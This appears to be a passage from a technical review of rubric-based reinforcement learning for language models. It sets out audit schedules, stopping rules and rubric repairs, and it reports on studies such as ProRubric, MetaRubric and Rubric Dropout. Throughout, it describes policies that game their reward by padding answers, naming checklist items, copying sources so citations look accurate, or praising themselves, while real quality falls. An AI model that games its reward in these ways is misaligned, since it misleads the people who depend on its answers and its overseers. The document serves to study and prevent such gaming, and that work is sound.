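The easiest way to get audit criteria is to hold out some of the rubric's criteria at random. In the fever example, a developer might hold out the criteria on rest and room temperature. Answer B meets both and Answer A meets neither, so this audit would confirm the false gain. Holding out criteria at random can catch a policy that has learned particular phrases, but the held-out criteria have the same gaps as the rubric they came from.

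Similarly, scores in the district study showed almost no inflation on the parallel form, which had new questions of the same kind, but showed gaps of six or seven months on the tests from another publisher and in another format.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study that proposed ProRubric, allows the same comparison for rewards. Its medical policies were trained on rubrics from another collection, RubricHub, so neither set of HealthBench criteria was used in training. When the reward was a weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose on the criteria that resembled the training rubrics, but its appropriateness fell by more than half on the physician-consensus criteria.

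The next table shows what a change of kind could look like for the fever rubric.

| Facet | Training criterion | New wording only | Different in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage decision | Says a doctor should see the baby today | Recommends a medical visit within the day | A parent who reads only the first two sentences knows how soon to act |
| Accuracy | States the temperature that counts as a fever | Gives the fever threshold for this age | A paediatrician finds no false statement that could delay care |
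| Home care | Mentions fluids | Advises frequent feeds | Every tip suits a two-month-old |
| Relevance | None | None | The parent would lose nothing useful only if no sentence were cut |

The last entry is hard to judge as written, so a grader would do better if asked directly whether the answer contains a passage that this parent doesn't need. People who have neither written nor seen the training rubric should write the audit criteria, working from the one-page statement of the construct. A developer with only one group of experts can instead train on the criteria specific to each prompt and reserve for the audit those that apply to every conversation.

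Broad criteria introduce their own errors. In one experiment, the ProRubric researchers added a criterion on scope and fit to every rubric. The training grader marked it unmet for 54.0 per cent of the untrained model's answers. Adding terms from the rubric to those answers raised the figure to 81.7 per cent, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1 per cent. The criterion could therefore detect padding but was barely sensitive to a missing decision. An audit using only this criterion would pass short, useless answers, so the developer should test audit criteria with deliberate edits too.

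The measured loss also depends on the audit grader. On the physician-consensus criteria, the smaller model lost 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 8.2 when graded by a model from the same family as the training grader. Using the training grader for the audit could therefore hide most of the loss.

### How many prompts, how often and when to stop

The audit should score the untrained model and each checkpoint on the same prompts, because this makes the difference in their scores less noisy than using a separate sample of prompts for each. In the ProRubric study, 200 medical prompts gave a 95 per cent interval of about ±4 points for this difference. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 50 prompts would give about ±8 points and 800 about ±2.

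Developers need to count rare, dangerous errors separately. If none of 300 sampled answers contains a dangerous triage error, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. A developer can get more information from the same budget by choosing prompts that are likely to produce such errors.

Different graders can also lead to different decisions. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI research systems on 65 questions using two graders. Google's system scored higher than OpenAI's with both, but the difference was statistically significant with only one. The developer should decide which grader to rely on before seeing the results, or require two graders to agree.

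When to measure depends on how fast a policy can go wrong. The ProRubric researchers retrained their medical policies and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps:

| Training reward | Start | Step 50 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55.8 | 35.9 | 23.8 |
| ProRubric | 55.8 | 50.3 | 35.3 |

These are appropriateness scores on 300 prompts, averaged over three runs. With the weighted sum, more than 60 per cent of the total drop in appropriateness came in the first sixth of training. An audit at the end would have found the damage too late to save most of the run. Checking every 10 steps up to step 50 and every 25 steps after that would be a sensible start. The checks should continue throughout training because other faults appear late. The planted habit of self-praise, for example, appeared after more than 450 steps.

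The developer should compare average scores over time instead of relying on correlations. Koretz points out that the correlation between Kentucky's state test and its audit test stayed stable while state scores became severely inflated.

No published threshold says what gap should stop a run, but the intervals suggest a rule. Suppose the audit uses 400 prompts, which gives about ±3 points:

| Audit score compared with the untrained model | Action while the reward is rising |
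|---|---|
| Up by more than 3 points | Continue, and report the audit gain beside the reward |
| Within 3 points at two checks in a row | Read the answers and enlarge the sample before going on |
| Down by more than 3 points | Pause and repeat the audit on new prompts |
| Down again on the new prompts | Stop, and return to the last checkpoint without a loss |

Repeating the check matters because frequent checks produce false alarms. If each check has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks would produce at least one in 22 per cent of harmless runs. For a facet such as triage, where a small loss could lead to deaths, the developer should apply the rule to that facet's own score and pause at a smaller drop.

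If the audit score stays flat, the developer has no evidence that the reward gain is an improvement, though this doesn't prove that training did harm. A small audit gain beside a large reward gain resembles Kentucky's mathematics results. The two gains can't be compared directly in raw points, because one set of criteria may be harder than the other. Dividing each gain by the spread of the untrained model's scores on the same criteria puts both gains on a common scale.

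### Fields where training helped

The damage in medicine was not typical of every field. The ProRubric researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing, and scored each on 200 prompts with four general criteria. The criteria were whether an answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's context, avoided repetition and useless material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The last column of the table, which is based on edits to the untrained models' answers, compares the reward for merely naming a checklist item with the reward for adding real but unrequested substance.

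| Field | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming, as a share of reward for substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | 32% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −8% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | 13% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | 7% |

The researchers' explanation is that medical policies could earn points both by merely naming items and by adding real material, while science policies had to add real material. Science criteria often ask for a derivation, and 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the science reward unchanged.

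This fits medicine and science but not writing. Adding unrequested substance to the untrained model's writing answers raised the reward by 18.9 points but cut the share that passed the criterion on repetition and useless material by 37.5 points, the largest cut in any field. Judging by those edits, training should have produced a loss, but it produced a gain. The researchers considered whether writing policies weave new material in instead of appending it, but placement made little difference in their tests. They leave the gain unexplained. The writing model had the lowest score before training, so it had more room to improve.

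Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, and human experts confirmed a gain. A language model extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the model from before this training graded the plans. A plan earned credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part satisfied the item and broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and using money and effort efficiently.

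Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0 per cent of comparisons and raised its average rating from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The separate questions gave a more mixed picture:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
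| Investigates the question soundly | 72.5% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Is feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans were better overall but more complicated, which an average rating would have hidden. The rubric did cover this, because efficiency was one of the guidelines. During training, efficiency scores rose under the model's own grader but fell under a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4. The loss of feasibility therefore looks more like the result of grader error than of a missing criterion. Experts judged 84 per cent of the rubric items at least necessary for a good plan, but that rating can't show whether the rubrics omitted anything.

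Goel and colleagues also stopped early. The training grader's overall score kept rising, but from about step 120 the stronger grader's score began to diverge from it, and later plans contained more unnecessary detail. They therefore kept the checkpoint from step 100. They had also limited plans to 750 words, much tighter than the limit of roughly 3,000 words that failed to protect appropriateness in the medical study. Nobody has tested whether the word limit, the guidelines or the early stop did most to preserve quality.

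The QUBRIC project offers evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on rewritten general questions and tested it on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning. The average score rose from 56.4 to 62.7. On the narrative benchmark, where a program checks for an exact answer, the score rose from 64.5 to 68.8, so a lenient grader can't account for that gain. Training with rubrics for the original questions raised the narrative score only to 64.7. Each figure comes from a single run, and a correct answer to a reasoning puzzle is weak evidence that advice is clear or relevant.

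### How a policy differs from a pupil

Score inflation that took years to build up in schools can appear within 50 training steps. This is partly because teachers have to notice which questions recur and then find a way to drill them, whereas GRPO reinforces answers that exploit a gap in the rubric once the policy produces some.

School time is also limited, so extra practice on one topic usually takes time from another. A policy with a generous length limit can add home-care advice without removing the triage decision, but the answer still gets worse because the parent has to search for that decision. Under a strict word limit, the advice would have to replace other content, as with topics in school, and an incomplete rubric can train the policy to leave out the wrong thing.

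Teachers may also keep teaching untested material because they think it matters. Nothing similar protects a policy's unrewarded skills unless the developer adds a strong penalty for drifting from the original model. In the medical study, that penalty removed most of the gain in coverage.

Audits are easier to carry out on policies than in schools. The Kentucky researchers had to compare different tests taken on different occasions, and the district researchers had to rule out low effort. A developer avoids both problems by scoring the same answer with the training rubric and the audit criteria. The developer can also compare the policy with the untrained model, and can undo training by returning to an earlier checkpoint, which a school can't do after four years of lessons.

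An audit test in schools loses value with use because pupils and teachers remember its questions. Audit criteria for a policy can also lose value, because the developer sees the scores even though the policy never trains on them. A developer who trains forty versions and keeps the one with the best audit score has begun to optimise for the audit criteria, including their gaps. Goel and colleagues used a model grader for decisions during development and consulted the human experts only once, at the end. A project with only written criteria can do the same by using one set to choose checkpoints and leaving a second set unused until it has a version it intends to release.

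## Repairing a rubric that leaves things out

Adding a criterion for each missing facet may not be enough to repair a rubric if the weights are still wrong. Suppose the developer of the invented fever rubric adds one criterion for relevance and one for clarity, each weighted the same as each of the existing ten. Answer A, which is short and sound, meets both, and the long Answer B meets neither. Each answer now meets seven of the twelve criteria, so they tie at 0.58. The new criteria separate Answer A from the version that buries its advice among muddled words, which scores 0.42, but home care still holds half the weight. If each facet also gets the weight the paediatricians chose, Answer A scores 0.90 and Answer B scores 0.15.

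When experts can't state weights, their choices between answers can narrow the weights down. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) starts with all the sets of weights that total 1 and give each component of quality at least 0.01. It then discards the sets that contradict an expert's preference between two answers. A test with 80 evaluators used between one and eight such preferences from each. Sometimes no set survives. This would happen with the original fever rubric if an expert preferred Answer A to its buried version, because the two score the same under any weights. The expert may have been inconsistent, or the components may not combine by addition, but a missing facet is a likely cause.

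### What testers do about a narrow test

Testers who find a gap in what a test covers usually add tasks or another method of assessment. This doesn't always prevent inflated scores. Kentucky's test used written answers and practical tasks, and its scores were still inflated.

Another option is to pair the checklist with an overall rating, so that the grader can credit qualities that no item mentions. Wood and Pugh found that such ratings seldom reveal progress that a checklist misses. The case for overall ratings is somewhat stronger in rubric rewards, because in the ProRubric experiments one overall score did less harm to medical policies than a weighted sum did. But the grader supplies the extra standards, so the developer can't inspect them.

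Time limits how many questions one examinee can answer. Matrix sampling covers more material by giving examinees different items from a large pool. If a district divides 60 mathematics questions into four sets of 15, each pupil answers 15 questions but the district's average reflects all 60. The National Assessment of Educational Progress uses this method. However, it makes pupils' individual scores harder to compare. GRPO compares individual answers to a prompt, so a developer can vary the criteria between prompts or training steps but must grade every answer in a group on the same criteria.

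Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed building an audit into the test. Each year's test would include new kinds of items that cover the same standards but that teachers could not have predicted from earlier tests. If pupils' gains on the familiar items don't carry over to the new ones, coaching is a likely reason. Researchers later tried such items in New York's mathematics tests. The trials tested whether the items could detect score inflation, so they don't show that the design leads teachers to broaden their lessons.

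A developer could similarly introduce a new kind of criterion at each stage of training and compare the policy's scores on the old and new criteria. Once the new criteria are part of the reward, the developer can no longer use them for auditing and has to keep a separate set out of training.

### New criteria from the policy's own answers

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for missing criteria while the policy trains. For each prompt, they take eight answers from the current policy and eight from a control, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. A language model compares the answers in pairs, identifies differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, they add about eight new criteria to the human-written ones for that step.

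Their mathematical argument assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the gradient, the direction and size of the training update, when the reward includes every criterion, and let $g_{\text{rubric}}$ be the gradient from the rubric alone. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\,\text{omitted}} |w_k|$$

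The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the omitted criteria. In the paediatricians' definition, relevance and clarity have a combined weight of 0.25, so a sound criterion for relevance would lower this ceiling by 60 per cent. The actual error may be much smaller than the ceiling. For example, an omitted facet that is the same in every answer causes no error. The result also assumes that the rubric's existing criteria have the right weights, but those in the fever rubric do not.

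Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares its answers to user instructions with a reference model's. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
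| With a fixed set of general criteria added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With new criteria, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |
| With new criteria, untrained model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |

The human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but adjusting for length removes the whole gain. New criteria raised the win rate by up to 8.6 points more, or 2.4 after the adjustment. On the length-adjusted win rate, the fixed general criteria did as well as the new criteria that used the previous step as control.

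Using the untrained model as the control gave the best length-adjusted result, though only by a small margin. We would expect this if padding builds up gradually, because a padded answer would be much longer than the untrained model's answer but only slightly longer than one from the previous step.

This method can add missing facets to a rubric. One of the new criteria discouraged listing too many things. But the method relies on a language model to identify which differences matter, and comparing two answers can't reveal a facet on which both fail equally.

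*DR Tulu* also writes new criteria at each training step. The model that writes them sees all the policy's answers to a prompt, along with the web pages and papers the policy retrieved. Positive criteria describe strengths or new information that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria describe bad behaviour. One negative criterion can, for example, penalise a policy for copying retrieved text word for word, which makes its citations look accurate. Training without these criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued.

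A web search can also improve the starting rubric by supplying facts that its writer lacks. One comparison used fixed rubrics written by a model. After 500 training steps, the average score on four benchmarks was 56.7 with rubrics written after a search and 55.6 with rubrics written from memory, up from 54.7 before this training. The rubrics written from memory raised the score on scientific literature questions by about 10 points but lowered it on the other three benchmarks, including HealthBench.

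To keep the list short, *DR Tulu* drops any evolving criterion on which all the answers score the same, then keeps those whose scores vary most. This favours criteria that divide the answers evenly over those that catch rare, serious errors. If one answer in sixteen gives false reassurance, the verdicts on a criterion that checks for it have a standard deviation of 0.24, while those on a layout preference that splits the answers evenly have one of 0.50. The initial criteria stay in place throughout, so any rule about a rare, serious error is better placed among them.

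### Criteria from several points of view

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add facets before training by having a language model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. The model writes three to seven criteria in each role, with weights from 1 to 3. The researchers then pool the criteria and remove only exact duplicates.

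One prompt asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written in a single role gives 3 points for listing all the companies. The pooled rubric gives 3 points for admitting that this is impractical and setting limits on the answer, which the single-role rubric omits.

The benefit doesn't come only from having more criteria. With Qwen2.5-3B as both writer and grader, the pooled rubrics reached 51.2 per cent accuracy on RewardBench-2, a test of how well a reward ranks answers. Repeating the single-role method five times and pooling the results reached 43.9 per cent.

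Fu and colleagues also trained a policy from the same small model on 2,000 user prompts, with GPT-4o as the rubric writer. These are its scores on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations:

| Quality | Untrained | One role | Five roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 40.6 | 43.0 | 55.1 |
| Instruction following | 34.0 | 35.5 | 42.0 |
| Context awareness | 16.9 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
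| Accuracy | 21.5 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| Completeness | 14.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| **Average** | **25.6** | **28.7** | **32.1** |

Most of the gain from using five roles came from communication quality, while accuracy and completeness were slightly lower than with one role. So the extra roles seem to have added the kind of facet that the fever rubric lacks.

When a model merged similar criteria from different roles, accuracy on RewardBench-2 fell from 51.2 to 46.2 per cent. Fu and colleagues suggest that repetition across roles can signal importance. If so, a requirement's weight depends partly on how many roles include it, and a developer with a blueprint can set that weight directly.

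Fu and colleagues use the same roles for every question, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their "user" is a professional who spends more than eight hours a day with AI assistants and resents wasted time. A parent, a triage nurse and a paediatrician would suit the fever rubric better. Real people would be better still, since one model may miss the same things in every role.

### Attacking the rubric before training

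*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for harmful answers that fail no criterion. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the fault. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, then a quality judge who hasn't seen the rubric checks that the fault is real and serious. If both checks succeed, another step revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new wording. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

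Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes faults but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes passing answers without deliberate faults | 72.80% |
| Criteria refined by comparing strong answers | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

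Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little. Most of the improvement depended on having a bad answer that had passed the rubric, which supports using paired edits.

The better rubrics also led to better policies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval rose from 28.93 to 33.64 per cent with RubricArmor, and to 30.24 with the rubrics written directly. Its score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 28.91 to 32.20 with RubricArmor, and to 29.60 with the rubrics written directly.

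On one benchmark, RubricArmor raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66 as accuracy improved, so it mostly sharpens existing criteria. But it sometimes adds a missing facet. In one example, a rubric checked only that the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair added a check on the answer's other facts.

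One model serves as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it tends to miss could survive every round. The method also counts only faults that substantially harm the task, so it might not count rambling in an otherwise clear answer, although such padding spread through the medical policies' answers during training.

### Rewording and reweighting during training

*MetaRubric* mainly addresses vague criteria and lenient graders. In one of its tests, an editor took answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent.

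The method therefore has the grader give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used. After each stage of training, the method shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep essential criteria above optional ones. It also rewords ambiguous criteria but must preserve their original requirements, so the revisions can't add a facet.

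Another part of the reward can. *MetaRubric* calculates

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \min(S,\, U) \times \frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where $S$ is the score from the criteria, $U$ is how well evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. The reweighted fever rubric gave both Answer A and its buried version 0.87. If $Q$ is 1 for Answer A and 0 for the buried version, and evidence supports all their claims, this formula gives 0.87 and 0.43. One general factor can thus supply relevance and clarity for every prompt, though its effect on training is unknown because every variant in the experiments kept it.

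The following accuracy scores are for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard, with one training run for each method:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.83 |
| Ordinary GRPO, original rubric | 10.56 |
| *MetaRubric* | 13.02 |
| *MetaRubric* without the evidence checks | 11.80 |
| *MetaRubric* with wording and weights frozen | 9.85 |
| New policy trained on the final rubric | 9.04 |

When the rubric's wording and weights were frozen, the method did no better than ordinary GRPO, so most of its gain seems to depend on changing the rubric as the policy changes. The final rubric was also a poor starting point for a new policy. One explanation is that its weights emphasise the errors of an already trained policy, and a new policy makes different ones.

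### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step and keeps at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore earns credit only some of the time. *Rubric Dropout* is the closest of these methods to matrix sampling, but it draws criteria from an existing rubric instead of a larger pool. It also doesn't reduce the grader's work, because the grader still marks every criterion.

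The next table shows scores from a stronger grader on other benchmarks, for policies trained from Qwen3-8B.

| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score in training | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline after the peak but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points more than the dropout run averaged late in training. To know when to stop, the developer would need to check the model regularly with an independent grader.

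Dropping too many criteria is harmful. At a drop rate of about 60 per cent, the average medical score late in training fell to 27.7, below the ordinary run's. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately in both fields and at all three model sizes tested. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped separately with an even chance, all three disappear only one time in eight, so a copy usually remains to reward the same phrase.

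Dropout leaves the relative weights of criteria unchanged on average, and it can't add missing criteria. If it removes five of the fever rubric's ten criteria at random, Answer B still scores higher 62 per cent of the time and Answer A only 14 per cent, with ties in the remaining 24 per cent.

*Rubric Dropout* also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ. That method's late medical average was 27.0, lower than with no intervention. This is a reason for caution about *DR Tulu*'s similar preference, although *DR Tulu* keeps replacing its criteria instead of only reweighting a fixed list.

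### What the repairs cost

Methods that generate many criteria also generate bad ones. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a 16-criterion rubric for a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. The answer could fit in one sentence. The rubric rewards brevity, but it also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses each of two medical names for the injury. A policy earns most of those points by writing more. In science training without dropout, every answer reached the length limit late in training.

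Extra criteria also increase the grader's work. Rezaei and colleagues' general rubrics had about 10 criteria each, so adding eight nearly doubles the number of verdicts. With sixteen answers per prompt, the eight new criteria require 128 more verdicts, plus the eight comparisons used to produce them. RubricArmor needs several model calls per round, but only before training, and more than half of its prompts stopped early. Large projects use a lot of compute in any case. *DR Tulu*'s final reinforcement learning run took 27,000 GPU hours, compared with 136 for the fine-tuning that preceded it.

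A changing rubric makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Adding criteria for relevance and clarity lowers Answer B's score from 0.70 to 0.58 even though the answer has not changed. *MetaRubric* changed 45.2 per cent of its HealthBench criteria at least once during training, so its reward curve reflects changes in both the policy and the rubric.

Testers deal with a similar problem by reusing some questions from one test to the next. A developer can solve it more easily by saving the answers from each checkpoint and regrading them all with the newest rubric. Keeping one frozen version of the rubric for reference also helps.

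### Choosing a repair

The table starts with grader error because a new criterion won't help if the grader credits answers that don't meet it. Each retest should use answers or judges that weren't used to find the fault.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful grader rejects much of the credit that the training grader gives | Grader error | Reword vague criteria, require evidence in the answer, or change the grader | Delete the required content and check that the credit disappears |
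| Experts working from the prompt alone name a requirement that no criterion covers | Missing facet | Write a criterion and give the facet its weight from the blueprint | Grade pairs of answers that differ only in that facet |
| A harmful edit leaves every verdict unchanged | Missing criterion, or one that is too narrow | Write a criterion for that kind of harm, not for the one sentence | Have other experts write new harmful edits |
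| The worse answer wins although every facet has criteria | Wrong weights | Take weights from the blueprint or from experts' choices | Grade new pairs whose order experts agree on |
| Extra tips make up for a dangerous error | Wrong rule for combining verdicts | Use a gate or regroup the criteria | Grade answers that combine the error with many tips |
| Strong answers tie although experts prefer one | Criteria too coarse, or a missing facet | Compare strong answers and write criteria for the differences | Grade new close pairs |
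| Reward rises while the audit score falls | A gap that the policy has learned to exploit | Return to an earlier checkpoint, compare later answers with the untrained model's, and add criteria | Use audit criteria that the developer hasn't yet consulted |
| Quality peaks and then declines as answers become formulaic | Too much training on predictable criteria | Stop earlier, or drop related criteria together at random | Continue the audit past the old peak |
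| Answers grow longer to satisfy minor or repeated criteria | Irrelevant or duplicate criteria | Delete or merge them, and keep each facet's total weight fixed | Check that every facet still has a criterion, then grade padded answers |
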